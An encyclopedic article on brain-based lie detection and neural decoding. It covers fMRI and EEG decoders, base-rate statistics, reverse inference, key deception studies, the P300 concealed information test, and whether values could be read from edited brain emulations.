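# Brain-based lie detection and neural decoding of attitudes, preferences and values

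## Brain signals, decoders and emulated brains

Brain-based lie detection is the attempt to judge from brain activity whether a person is lying or concealing knowledge. It is part of neural decoding, a wider field in which researchers use brain data to infer mental states, such as which picture a volunteer is looking at, which of two snacks they will choose, or whether they hold an attitude they do not admit to. Most lie-detection research uses one of two noninvasive methods, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) or electroencephalography (EEG). Companies have sold lie tests based on both, and courts have mostly refused to admit the results.

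The same methods could also apply to brain emulations, which do not exist yet. A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's processing closely enough to behave as that brain would. Its operators could record its every state and could also alter it. If they altered it and it then professed certain values, they would have to decide whether to believe it. An emulation seems easier to assess than a living person in a scanner, but how much easier depends on how the present methods work and what makes them fail.

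### What fMRI and EEG record

Neurons store almost no energy. When a patch of brain works harder, its blood supply rises over the next few seconds and brings more oxygen than the cells use. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has different magnetic properties with and without oxygen, and an MRI scanner can detect the difference. Seiji Ogawa and his colleagues described this blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal in 1990, and most fMRI relies on it.

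The scanner divides the brain into small boxes called voxels, typically two or three millimetres on a side, and takes a reading from each every second or two. One voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. The blood's response to a brief event peaks about five seconds afterwards and takes well over ten seconds to die away, so the responses to two thoughts a second apart overlap. The readings have no meaning as absolute numbers, so researchers always compare one condition with another, such as lying with answering truthfully.

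EEG measures voltage at the scalp, some millionths of a volt, produced by large numbers of neurons that lie side by side and receive input at the same moment. The electric field reaches the electrodes with practically no delay, so EEG can follow brain activity from one millisecond to the next. It is poor at locating that activity, because the skull blurs the voltage over several centimetres and many different arrangements of sources inside the head would produce the same pattern outside it. The response to a single event is usually smaller than the brain's background rhythms, so experimenters repeat the event many times and average the recordings. Most EEG tests for concealed knowledge depend on the P300, a deflection that stands out after averaging and follows a rare or meaningful stimulus by 300 milliseconds or more.

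Neither fMRI nor EEG can resolve individual neurons or their spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which neurons signal to one another. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives both methods only limited coverage for this reason. To record spikes in humans, doctors have to put electrodes into the brain, which they do only in clinical settings and in very small volumes of tissue.

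### How researchers build and test a decoder

Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) define decoding as the use of neuroimaging data to classify mental activity. The tool that does the classifying, the decoder, is a statistical model, and the simplest kind is a weighted sum with a threshold. Suppose that researchers want to tell lies from truthful answers. They scan volunteers who answer some questions truthfully and, on instruction, answer others with a lie. Each answer is one trial, and each trial has a label, "lie" or "truth", together with a list of voxel readings x₁, x₂, … xₙ. The decoder computes

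score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and classes the trial as a lie if the score exceeds the threshold. A fitting procedure chooses the weights w so that the scores of the two kinds of trial fall as far apart as possible. A large weight does not show that the tissue in that voxel has anything to do with lying. A voxel that registers nothing but the subject's breathing can end up with a large weight, because subtracting it removes the same disturbance from the voxels that matter.

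A scan of the whole brain yields tens of thousands of voxels, while an experiment may have only a hundred or so trials. With so many weights to adjust, the fitting procedure can nearly always find a combination that separates the training trials perfectly, even if their labels were assigned at random. Success on those trials is therefore no evidence that the decoder works, so researchers keep some labelled trials out of the fitting and measure how often the finished decoder labels them correctly. In cross-validation they repeat this, holding out a different portion each time, and average the results. If the held-out trials influence any earlier choice, such as which voxels to include, the measured accuracy will be too high.

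The data researchers hold out of training determine what a test of the decoder can show. Success on unseen trials from the same volunteers shows that the decoder works on those volunteers. To show that it works on new people, researchers have to hold out all the data from some volunteers. To show that it works on different questions or different motives for lying, they have to test it on data with those differences. All these tests require ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of the right answer. Laboratory experimenters have it because they told the volunteers when to lie.

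### Group averages and single persons

Many brain-imaging studies test only whether the average signal in some region is higher, across a group of people, when they lie than when they tell the truth. These studies don't build a decoder, but it is easy to mistake a statistically significant difference for the ability to detect individual lies.

Let d be the distance between the two averages, divided by the spread of readings around each average. In a comparison of two groups of n people, the usual test statistic is about d√(n/2), so a large enough sample will make any real difference significant, however small. A larger sample does not raise the chance of classifying one person correctly. If the readings in both conditions follow bell curves of the same width, the best threshold lies midway between the averages and classifies a share Φ(d/2) of people correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal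 distribution. When d is small, that share is close to one half, the same as guessing. Similarly, a big survey would show that men are taller than women on average, but nobody could reliably tell a person's sex from a height of 170 centimetres.

### Sensitivity, specificity and base rate

A lie test can fail by clearing a liar or by flagging an honest person. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of liars it flags, and its specificity, c, is the share of honest people it clears. Lowering the threshold for flagging someone catches more liars but also flags more honest people. A single accuracy figure does not show where the threshold was set.

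A judge or an employer usually wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that a person who has just failed the test was in fact lying. The answer depends as well on the base rate, p, the share of liars among the people who take it. Suppose that N people do. Of these, pN are lying, and the test flags s·p·N of them. The remaining (1 − p)N are honest, and the test wrongly flags a share 1 − c of them, which comes to (1 − c)(1 − p)N. The chance that a positive result is right is the number of liars flagged divided by the number of all people flagged, and N cancels out:

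s·p / (s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p))

If liars are rare, most of the people a test flags can be honest even when its false alarm rate is low. A positive result multiplies the odds that a person is lying by s/(1 − c), where s is the proportion of liars the test flags and c is the proportion of honest people it clears. If the test flags liars and honest people equally often, this ratio is one and the result doesn't change the odds.

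Brain data don't provide p, the base rate of lying. Laboratory studies commonly set it at one half, since the volunteers lie on half of the trials. Nobody knows the rate among job applicants or defendants, and a test that did well in the laboratory can do much worse with these groups even if its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

### Reverse inference

In November 2007, a newspaper article claimed to show how voters felt about the American presidential candidates, based on brain scans of volunteers looking at pictures of them. According to the article, people with a poor opinion of John Edwards felt disgust when they saw him. The evidence was increased activity in the insula, a region the writers associated with negative emotions. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack later included this and similar claims in his lecture slides as examples of a common mistake.

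Reverse inference is the step from "this region was active" to "this mental process took place." It is unreliable when a region responds to many things. Activity in the insula, for example, does not by itself show that a person felt disgust, because the insula also responds to pain, to the person's own heartbeat and to much else. Many different tasks activate each region of the brain, as *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a primer on a related imaging method, points out.

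In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, Poldrack (2006) grants that such inferences are not deductively valid but holds that they can still provide some information, and he used a large database of published imaging results to estimate how much. His analysis is Bayesian and has the same structure as the formula for a positive test result, where s is now the probability that the region is active when the process is occurring, 1 − c is the probability that it is active when the process is absent, and p is the probability of the process before anyone looked at the scan. If a region becomes active in almost every task, s and 1 − c are nearly equal, so seeing it active barely changes the probability of the process. Activity is more informative when the region is selective for the process, and few regions are very selective.

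Some researchers took Poldrack's critique to mean that every reverse inference is invalid. *When fixing problems kills personal development*, an fMRI study that itself relies on such inferences, calls that conclusion overly pessimistic. It is better to measure how reliable a given inference is than to accept or reject all of them. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* describes decoding across many studies as a way to do this. If a decoder identifies the right process in data from unfamiliar experiments, that justifies some confidence in it, but only for choosing among the alternatives in its training data. A decoder trained on lies and truthful answers will sort every brain scan into one of those two classes, including the scan of an honest person who is frightened.

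Researchers looking for the neural basis of valuing often study the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. The review *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* notes that thinking about oneself, moral judgement and planning for the future also engage this region. Activity there while a person considers her religion, for example, could reflect any of these.

### Brain emulations, edited and unedited

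Zanichelli and colleagues, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 framework, use "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their causes. An emulation matches the outputs because it implements the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may write convincingly in her style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make up a plausible one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

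The distinction determines what a readout could show. The diary model might express all of its author's values, but a complete record of its internal states would still be a record of the model, and might not correspond to anything in her. The same caution applies to projects that fit a model to recorded data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. Whether the result would count as an emulation depends on how closely its inner workings match the brain's, and accurate predictions alone cannot establish that.

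No one has emulated a human brain. The largest brain map so far covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Berg, Beckett and colleagues published it in September 2026 in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (a connectome is a complete wiring diagram of a nervous system). It contains more than 166,000 neurons, compared with about 140,000 in a 2024 map of a female fly's brain, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. The largest piece of human brain reconstructed in enough detail to show individual synapses, the contacts between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it holds some 16,000 identified cells, of which human proofreaders had fully checked 104. Recording neurons' activity is harder still. No one has recorded more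 than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, even at slow speeds. Larval zebrafish come closest, at around 80 per cent.

Running models of the fly's brain exist, and their makers have made large claims about them. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly by connecting a model of the fly's brain to a simulated body. The brain model came from a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had not released its new work linking the model to the body. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), the brain model takes its pattern of connections and number of contacts from a map of the brain, but another model predicted which chemical each synapse uses. The modellers gave every neuron the same firing threshold and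 time constants because nobody can measure these cell by cell. Experimenters activated the neurons that the model had identified in living flies' brains, and some of its predictions held while others failed. Reviewing a later wave of fly demonstrations, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies".

Larger simulations don't reproduce a particular individual's brain. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* reported that in 2025 a team ran a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The modellers drew on databases of cell types and connections, so the result is a typical mouse cortex. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by one of the contributors to the 2025 report, says the first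 running emulation of a human brain is "likely in the next few decades".

An edited emulation is a brain emulation in which someone has deliberately changed connections or parameters. An operator might weaken the circuits behind a phobia, or try to make the emulated person more patient or more loyal to the operator. If she professes loyalty after a loyalty edit, the edit may have changed what she cares about or only what she says, or she may be trying to avoid another edit. Her testimony is therefore weak evidence, and the operator would have to examine what happens inside the emulation. Could anyone tell from a complete record of that activity what she sincerely values, meaning the values she both professes and holds? There is no emulation to test, so the evidence has to come from living human brains, the philosophy of mind and attempts to read the internal states of artificial neural networks.

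## What fMRI lie detection measures

A lie, in the usual sense, is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive someone. Someone who misremembers the date of a meeting and gives the wrong one has made a mistake, not told a lie. A person who tries to mislead but has the facts wrong may be lying even if the statement turns out to be true. A brain test for lying therefore has to detect how an assertion relates to the speaker's beliefs and intentions, or something that reliably accompanies that relation.

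### Lies told on instruction

Experimenters usually know which answers are lies because they instruct volunteers to lie. In one of the earliest fMRI experiments, volunteers received two playing cards and had to admit to having one and deny having the other as cards appeared on a screen. In another, each volunteer secretly picked a number between three and eight and then denied having picked any of them, so one denial was false and the rest were true. Kozel, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Detecting Deception Using Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, staged a mock theft. Volunteers "stole" either a ring or a watch, put it in a locker and denied in the scanner that they had taken either object. They also answered neutral questions, such as whether they lived in the United States.

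Researchers usually subtract the brain activity measured during truthful answers from the activity measured during lies, then look for regions where the difference is reliably above zero. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen (2013), in *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector*, point out that any other difference between the two kinds of trial will also show up in the result.

These laboratory denials meet only part of the definition of a lie. The volunteers knowingly say something false, but they do so because a researcher asked them to, and they have little or nothing to lose if the scan detects the lie. A real liar usually has something at stake and may be anxious about being caught, which also changes brain activity. Instructed lying leaves out the decision to lie as well. For these reasons, Greene and Paxton (2009), in *Patterns of neural activity associated with honest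 and dishonest moral decisions*, do not regard it as genuinely dishonest behaviour.

### Regions that respond more strongly to lies

A 2014 meta-analysis used activation likelihood estimation to combine 28 comparisons of lying with truth-telling from 23 fMRI studies of healthy young adults. The studies reported the coordinates of 321 points in total where their signal differences were greatest. Because the exact location of each point is uncertain, the method treats it as the centre of a small cloud of probability. It then checks where the clouds from different studies overlap more than they would if the points were scattered at random.

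The regions that passed this test were the dorsolateral and ventrolateral prefrontal cortex (the upper and lower parts of the side of the frontal lobe), the inferior parietal lobule, the anterior insula and the upper part of the frontal lobe's inner surface. No region was active in all or nearly all of the studies. Differences in tasks, scanners and statistical thresholds may explain some of the variation. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, a 2012 overview, had noted that even studies with similar procedures did not fully replicate one another, although most found more prefrontal activity when people lied or concealed something.

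Studies usually find no brain region that is more active when people tell the truth than when they lie. Most neuroscientists conclude that lying takes more effort than telling the truth, because a liar has to hold back the true answer and produce a plausible substitute. Experiments that alter brain activity provide some evidence that the frontal lobe plays a causal role. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen describe one in which stimulating the frontal lobe through the scalp slowed volunteers' untruthful answers, and another in which stimulating a neighbouring area made people better at lying. These results suggest that frontal areas help people lie. But a lie detector needs a signal that is specific to lying, and the experiments don't show that these areas are involved only in lying.

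### The same responses without a lie

The regions in the meta-analysis also respond to attention, memory and mental control, all of which differ between lie trials and truth trials in most of these experiments. In the number task, for example, the number a volunteer picked stands out from the others before she lies about it, because she remembers choosing it and is waiting for it to appear.

Jonathan Hakun and his colleagues tested whether this was enough to produce the supposed signs of deception. Three volunteers each picked a number. In one condition they denied having picked it, and in another they watched the numbers without answering. In all three volunteers, the chosen number produced more activity in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex than the other numbers did, whether they were lying or only watching. The sample was tiny, but a second group reached a similar result with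 a different task. Gamer and his colleagues had volunteers memorise a banknote and a playing card and then look at these and other items, pressing a button for each one to show that they had seen it. Although the volunteers made no statement, true or false, the memorised items produced more activity in the same prefrontal and insular areas that earlier studies had linked to lying.

Deception researchers may therefore have been measuring recognition or attention much of the time. Recognition could still be useful, and tests for concealed knowledge deliberately rely on it, but it doesn't show that someone is lying, because a witness who saw the murder weapon would recognise it too.

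Controlling for attention and memory would not solve the problem completely. Liars often have to keep two versions of events in mind and suppress the truthful answer, and both engage general-purpose control regions, but honest people sometimes do similar work. A truthful account of an assault may take more self-control than a lie about the colour of a playing card. A test that measures effort could class the victim's account as a lie and might miss a liar who has rehearsed.

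### Cheating without instruction

Greene and Paxton wanted to study lies that people chose to tell. They told volunteers that the experiment was about predicting the future, and that people might do it better when their predictions were private and earned them money. Each trial was a computerised coin flip worth a few dollars. In some trials the volunteers recorded their prediction first. In others they kept it to themselves and, after seeing the result, reported whether they had been right. They won money if they said yes and lost it if they said no.

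Greene and Paxton could not see the private predictions, so they judged honesty by how often each person claimed to have been right. Of the 35 volunteers in the analysis, they classed 14 as dishonest. These people claimed success in at least 69 per cent of these trials, and in 84 per cent on average. They classed another 14 as honest, and this group averaged 52 per cent, about what honest guessing would produce. The other seven were in between.

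When the honest volunteers admitted a wrong guess and lost money, their brains showed no more activity than when they lost money with no chance to cheat. The dishonest volunteers showed extra activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex when they claimed wins in the trials that allowed cheating. However, their strongest and most widespread activity in control regions came when they admitted wrong guesses, so a lie detector that looked for activity in these regions would have responded most strongly when they were being honest. These admissions took them 800 milliseconds on average, compared with 611 for losses when they had no chance to cheat.

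Greene and Paxton suggest that the activity may reflect deciding whether to lie, whichever way the decision goes. They concluded from the honest group that people are honest mainly because they are not tempted, rather than because they resist temptation. National Geographic's *Will vs. Grace* questioned how they set aside the cheats' occasional honesty, which does look like resistance.

Later research found that the relation between control activity and honesty depends on the person. According to *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty*, a 2020 commentary on work by Speer and colleagues, more activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, part of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, was associated with a lower chance of cheating on a given trial among habitual cheats and a higher chance among people who were usually honest. In a follow-up, *Different Neural Mechanisms Underlie Non-habitual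 Honesty and Non-habitual Cheating*, Speer and colleagues argued that people need control to depart from their own habit. An examiner would therefore have to know whether a person was usually honest before interpreting the signal.

The coin-flip experiment also shows how hard it is to study real lies. Someone who guesses correctly half the time and claims 84 wins in 100 trials has told about 34 lies, but nobody can say which of the 84 claims were false. Without labels for single lies, the researchers could not train a decoder to detect them. A model based on activity in five brain regions accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in how often people claimed to have won, but the researchers fitted it to the same 35 people and had not tested it on anyone new.

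### Intentions and motives

A person can deceive someone without saying anything false. If a card player expects her opponent to disbelieve her, she can mislead him by telling the truth about her hand. *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, a 2015 fMRI study, let players freely choose their messages and counted a true message as deceptive when the sender expected the other player not to act on it. The paper argues that brain activity can reveal the intention behind such a message.

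*Neural mechanisms of deception in a social context* (Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment. Messages meant to deceive, whether true or false, were associated with more activity than honest messages in the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, and in two other areas. The prefrontal regions prominent in the meta-analysis were not among these areas. The temporoparietal junction is involved in working out what other people think, which a player has to do to mislead an opponent. A volunteer who denies having a playing card doesn't need to think about anyone else's beliefs. Neither result is a pure measure of deceit, because people also think about what others believe when teaching or comforting them.

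People usually lie for a reason, and a decoder may detect the reason instead of the lie. Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, examined this problem with signalling games, in which one player knows something the other doesn't and sends a message about it. Players who lie to win money are also making a selfish choice, so a decoder trained on their brain data could score well by detecting selfishness. It would then miss a lie told to benefit someone else and flag a selfish person who told the truth.

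Lee and colleagues developed a way to test for such confounds and found that much of their decoders' predictive power came from processes other than deception. They proposed a remedy called dual-goal tuning, which adjusts a decoder so that it predicts deception but not the confounding process. This is more demanding than the usual practice of choosing the most accurate decoder, but it can only address confounds that researchers have thought of and measured. For example, a decoder that no longer responds to selfishness might still respond to fear of punishment.

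Other researchers have tried to detect the motive behind a lie. Kim and Kim (2021), in *Neural Representation in mPFC Reveals Hidden Selfish Motivation in White Lies*, studied lies that benefit both the liar and someone else, where an observer can't tell whether the motive is self-interest or kindness. They compared activity patterns in the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, with the patterns from clearly selfish and clearly altruistic lies, and used the degree of resemblance to measure selfish motivation. This comes closer than most lie detection to measuring what someone cares about, but experimenters can't verify a volunteer's motive the way they can verify which card they assigned her. The supporting evidence was indirect. For instance, people whose patterns in one part of this region looked more like those for selfish lying told the mutually beneficial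 lies faster.

### Accuracy for single answers and single people

Most fMRI studies of lying report only group averages. By early 2014 only two had reported their accuracy at classifying single answers. *Telling truth from lie in individual subjects with fast event-related fMRI* (Langleben, Loughead and colleagues, 2005) reported 78 per cent accuracy with a standard statistical model. Another group applied machine learning to the same data and achieved 88 per cent. Volunteers in that experiment pressed one of two buttons much less often than the other, and the rarer press went with telling the truth. The classifiers may therefore have learned to distinguish a rare movement from a common one instead of truth from lies.

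Other studies pooled each person's lies and, separately, their truthful answers, then compared the two, which reduces noise. Their accuracy ranged from 69 to 100 per cent. Most of these studies share the attention and memory confounds, which a more powerful classifier doesn't remove and may even exploit more effectively.

In most of these studies, every volunteer lies in some trials and tells the truth in others, and accuracy measures how well the method tells the two kinds of trial apart. An investigator has the harder task of deciding whether a suspect's single account is true, without a set of the suspect's known lies for comparison. Measuring sensitivity and specificity for that task requires a study that includes both people who are lying about the matter in question and people who are not.

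The volunteers in these studies also tend to be young, healthy students, unlike many of the people who might face a lie test. In one study, many criminal offenders with antisocial personality disorder, a condition marked by persistent disregard for other people's rights, did not show the usual prefrontal response when they lied on instruction. Scanners also differ, and Kozel, Laken and colleagues (2009) observed in *Replication of Functional MRI Detection of Deception* that nobody had yet reported repeating such results on a different one. One of the authors worked for Cephos, which had been selling fMRI lie tests since 2006. According to Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen, Cephos and its competitor No Lie MRI advertised accuracy as high as 90 per cent.

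### The mock sabotage experiment

Kozel, Johnson and colleagues (2009), in *Functional MRI Detection of Deception After Committing a Mock Sabotage Crime*, ran one of the few studies that included both guilty and innocent people. They randomly assigned volunteers to two groups. One group damaged and stole compact discs containing incriminating video footage and collected an envelope from a researcher. The other group did neither. In the scanner, everyone had to claim to have collected the envelope and deny the sabotage, so the first group lied about the sabotage and the second about the envelope.

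The volunteers also did the ring-and-watch task. The researchers knew what each person had taken, so they could use this task to check whether their method worked on that person. It gave the right answer for 25 of 36 people, or 69 per cent. The researchers analysed the sabotage data only for these 25 and reached a determination for 24. The method correctly identified all nine saboteurs, a sensitivity of 100 per cent. It cleared only five of the 15 innocent people, a specificity of 33 per cent, and flagged the other ten as liars.

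Suppose 101 people take such a test and one of them is guilty. The test flags the guilty person and about 67 (two-thirds) of the 100 innocent people. One of the 68 people flagged is guilty, so the chance that a particular flagged person is guilty is under 1.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent before the test. A positive result multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1 ÷ ⅔, or 1.5.

A negative result could be more useful. If the test catches every liar, anyone it clears must be innocent, and Kozel and colleagues suggested it might help rule out suspects. In the example it would clear 33 of the 100 innocent people. But nine saboteurs are too few to establish that the sensitivity is 100 per cent. A test that catches only 80 per cent of liars would still catch nine out of nine about 13 per cent of the time. If its true sensitivity were 80 per cent, a negative result would multiply the odds of guilt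 by 0.2 ÷ 0.33, or 0.6, which is far too little to clear anyone. The method also failed the ring-and-watch check for 11 of the 36 volunteers, so it could give people like them no result.

### A comparison with the polygraph

The polygraph records sweating, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, which change with arousal. Supporters of fMRI argue that it should do better because it records the brain activity that produces the lie rather than the body's reaction to it. Langleben (2016) and his colleagues tested both methods on the same people. Each of 28 volunteers secretly wrote down a number from three to eight, then denied having written each number in that range, once in the scanner and once connected to a polygraph, in varying order. Three experts then used the scans, and three others used the polygraph charts, to judge independently which number each volunteer had written.

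With random guessing, an expert would be right one time in six. Based on the majority verdict of three experts, fMRI identified the number for 24 of the 28 volunteers and the polygraph for 20. The fMRI experts had never worked on deception and got 15 minutes of training, whereas each polygraph examiner had at least 20 years of experience. This is one of the field's better results because the experts did not know the answers and both methods were tested on the same task.

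The advantage of fMRI over the polygraph is less certain than the published analysis suggests. That analysis found that individual fMRI experts were 24 per cent more likely than polygraph experts to identify the number (p < 0.001). It counted each expert's judgement separately, although experts who looked at the same scan mostly agreed. When the majority verdicts for each volunteer are compared, fMRI was right and the polygraph wrong for seven people, and the reverse was true for three. Ten tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

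The reported specificity of 97 per cent for fMRI measures how often experts ruled out numbers that volunteers weren't concealing, not how often they cleared honest people. All 28 volunteers were concealing a number. Each also had five numbers they weren't concealing, so an expert who picked the wrong one still correctly ruled out the other four. Even random guessing would give a specificity of 83 per cent. The study can't show how often fMRI would accuse an honest person, which is where Kozel's test did badly. Langleben and his colleagues acknowledge that the lack of honest participants limits how far their results apply to the real world.

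Whenever the majority verdicts of the two methods agreed, which happened for 17 people, the verdict was correct. The researchers suggest that using both tests could reduce false accusations. Only one volunteer misled both methods, though, and the two picked different numbers for that person. A study with more errors would test the idea better. No Lie MRI, whose method came from Langleben's earlier research, paid for part of the study, along with the US Army Research Office and the University of Pennsylvania. The paper states that the funders had no part in conducting the study.

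### The case for further trials

The alternative to a lie test is usually human judgement, and people are bad at spotting lies. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen cite research in which people distinguished strangers' lies from truths about 54 per cent of the time, and police officers, lawyers and psychiatrists did no better. A test could be far from perfect and still do better than that. It also doesn't have to detect lying itself, as long as what it detects reliably accompanies lying in the situation where someone uses it. Similarly, fever is useful to doctors even though it isn't specific to one disease.

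Supporters of fMRI lie detection still have to show that the link between brain activity and lying holds outside the laboratory. *Transformative trustbuilding*, an online post, reproduces a 2012 proposal for publicly funded clinical trials at several research centres. Langleben's paper calls for trials with honest participants and realistic rewards and risks. By calling for trials, these supporters accept much of the critics' case, since trials would be unnecessary if the laboratory results were enough. Opancina, Sebek and Janjic (2024) go further in *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection*, proposing to combine fMRI with interrogation in emergencies such as an imminent terrorist attack. They cite the 24 per cent advantage over the polygraph, but that figure comes from volunteers who followed instructions and were all concealing something. A terrorism suspect might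 not cooperate and could well be innocent.

Newer studies examine parts of lying that the early experiments left out. Setionago (2026), in *Brain signals can reveal when a person is preparing*, describes a *NeuroImage* study of the period before a person speaks. Its findings suggest that preparing to lie takes a distinct mental effort that shows up in brain recordings. If so, researchers might be able to separate the lie from the movements and speech that deliver it. This would not separate lying from other kinds of effort, and Greene and Paxton's dishonest volunteers showed the most control activity when they were about to tell the truth.

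*Loss contexts enhance dorsolateral prefrontal interpersonal neural synchrony*, also from June 2026, examined how closely prefrontal activity in two people rises and falls together when one gives the other deceptive advice. Synchrony during successful deception was greater when there was money to lose, although the researchers had expected it to be greater when there was money to win. They point out that conventional analyses can link brain activity to behaviour in one context but offer little evidence that the link will hold in another.

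In *Castles in the Sky* (2026), the most recent overall assessment, Rustad and Brennen review about 20 years of research to consider whether fMRI could tell lies from truth in criminal investigations. They conclude that, at its current accuracy, fMRI is "not suited for use as a lie detector". They cite the unreliability of the method, the difficulty of using group results to judge one statement by one person, and the ease with which an uncooperative subject can defeat the test.

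## Detecting concealed knowledge with EEG

Recognition confounds fMRI lie tests, but investigators can also test for it deliberately. Suppose someone kills a man with a screwdriver and the police keep the weapon secret. A suspect who recognises the screwdriver as the weapon knows something an outsider should not.

Recognising a murder weapon doesn't make a suspect the killer, or even a liar. A neighbour who read about the weapon in the press after a leak would recognise it too, and might say so openly. For this reason, Rissman and Murphy (2024), in *Brain-Based Memory Detection and the New Science of Mind Reading*, distinguish memory detection from lie detection. Memory detection compares a person's responses to things she has encountered before with her responses to things that are new to her.

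### How the concealed information test works

The psychologist David Lykken published the first influential version of the concealed information test in 1959 as the "guilty knowledge test". He measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating. In a mock-crime experiment, he detected 88 per cent of the guilty volunteers and accused none of the innocent ones. Researchers began to use the P300 for the same purpose in the late 1980s.

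In the screwdriver case, the examiner would first choose four other weapons that would seem just as likely to an outsider, such as a chisel, an ice pick, a knife and scissors. The screwdriver is the probe and the other four are the irrelevant items. The examiner adds a sixth word, such as "razor", as the target. The suspect presses one button whenever she sees the target and a different button for every other word. The six words appear on a screen in random order, many times each, while electrodes record the voltage at her scalp. The examiner then averages the recordings for each type of item.

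The P300 follows events that are both infrequent and meaningful. To someone who knows nothing about the killing, "screwdriver" is one of five words other than the target, "razor", and these five make up most of what she sees. Someone who knows how the man died distinguishes the screwdriver from the other weapons, so it is both rare and meaningful to her and evokes a larger P300 than the irrelevant items do. The target should evoke a large P300 in everybody. If it doesn't, the suspect was not paying attention or the recording is poor.

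This explanation does not involve lying. According to *A meta-analysis of the P3 amplitude in tasks requiring deception*, the P300 (also called the P3) grows when an item is salient and shrinks when a task demands mental effort. If lying takes effort, it could make the P300 smaller. Taha, Baykara and Alakuş (2025) are therefore mistaken to suggest in *Neurophysiological Approaches to Lie Detection* that a P300 shows that a person is being deceptive.

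The examiner still has to decide whether the difference between probe and irrelevant items is more than noise. In 1991 Lawrence Farwell and Emanuel Donchin introduced a way to do this for a single person. A computer averages a random sample of the probe trials and another of the irrelevant trials, notes which average has the larger P300, and repeats this many times. If the probe average has the larger P300 in, say, 90 per cent of the draws, the examiner concludes that the suspect recognises the probe. Some examiners set a separate threshold for clearing a suspect and call anything in between indeterminate. With a single cutoff of 90 per cent, noise alone would flag an uninformed suspect about one time in ten.

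### The risk to an uninformed suspect

Examiners can reduce that risk by asking about several details of the crime. Suppose each question has five equally plausible items, one of which is the probe. An uninformed person has no reason to respond more to one item than another, so the probe will produce her largest response one time in five. If the questions are independent, the chance that this happens on all k questions is (1/5)ᵏ, which is 4 per cent for two questions, 0.8 per cent for three and 0.03 per cent for five.

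A culprit may have forgotten some details or never noticed them, so it would be unwise to require a perfect score. If the examiner asks six questions and flags anyone who responds most to the probe on at least four, the chance of flagging an uninformed person is

15(1/5)⁴(4/5)² + 6(1/5)⁵(4/5) + (1/5)⁶ ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 per cent. The three terms are the chances of exactly four, five and six such responses. If an informed person responds most to the probe 80 per cent of the time, the test will flag her with a probability of 0.90. A positive result then multiplies the odds that the suspect knows these details by 0.90 ÷ 0.017, or about 53. The corresponding figure for the fMRI test of mock saboteurs was 1.5.

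The concealed information test is one of the few tests that let the examiner set the false alarm rate before testing anyone. Meijer and Verschuere (2014), in *What's on your mind?*, contrast it with ordinary lie detectors, which can be used in many more situations but produce more false positives. The concealed information test can only be used when investigators know details that innocent people do not.

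The calculation also depends on the items being equally plausible. A gun among household objects would stand out to anybody, and even among other weapons it might stand out to a gun enthusiast or to someone who guesses that it was the murder weapon. If uninformed people respond most strongly to the probe 40 per cent of the time instead of 20, the chance of flagging one of them in the six-question test rises from 1.7 to 18 per cent. Repeating the words more often would not help, because repetition reduces only noise and the extra response is real.

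Leaked information is a more serious problem. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* describes two experiments in which innocent people who had learned the details of a mock crime responded like the guilty when tested immediately. After a delay, they responded more weakly than the guilty because they had forgotten more. Some researchers reworded the questions to ask what suspects did instead of what they knew, but in one study this still flagged half of the informed innocent people, and a later study found no benefit. A simpler safeguard is to show suspects the items beforehand so that they can explain how they know any of them.

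### How well the P300 test performs

In Farwell and Donchin's main experiment, 20 volunteers each took part in one of two mock espionage scenarios and were tested on both, so each person was an informed subject in one test and an uninformed subject in the other. The method gave no verdict in five of the 40 tests (12.5 per cent) and was right in the other 35. A second experiment with four people who had committed minor offences gave similar results. These samples are too small to show that the method is infallible. A test that was wrong 8 per cent of the time would still have about a one in 20 chance of getting 35 independent cases right.

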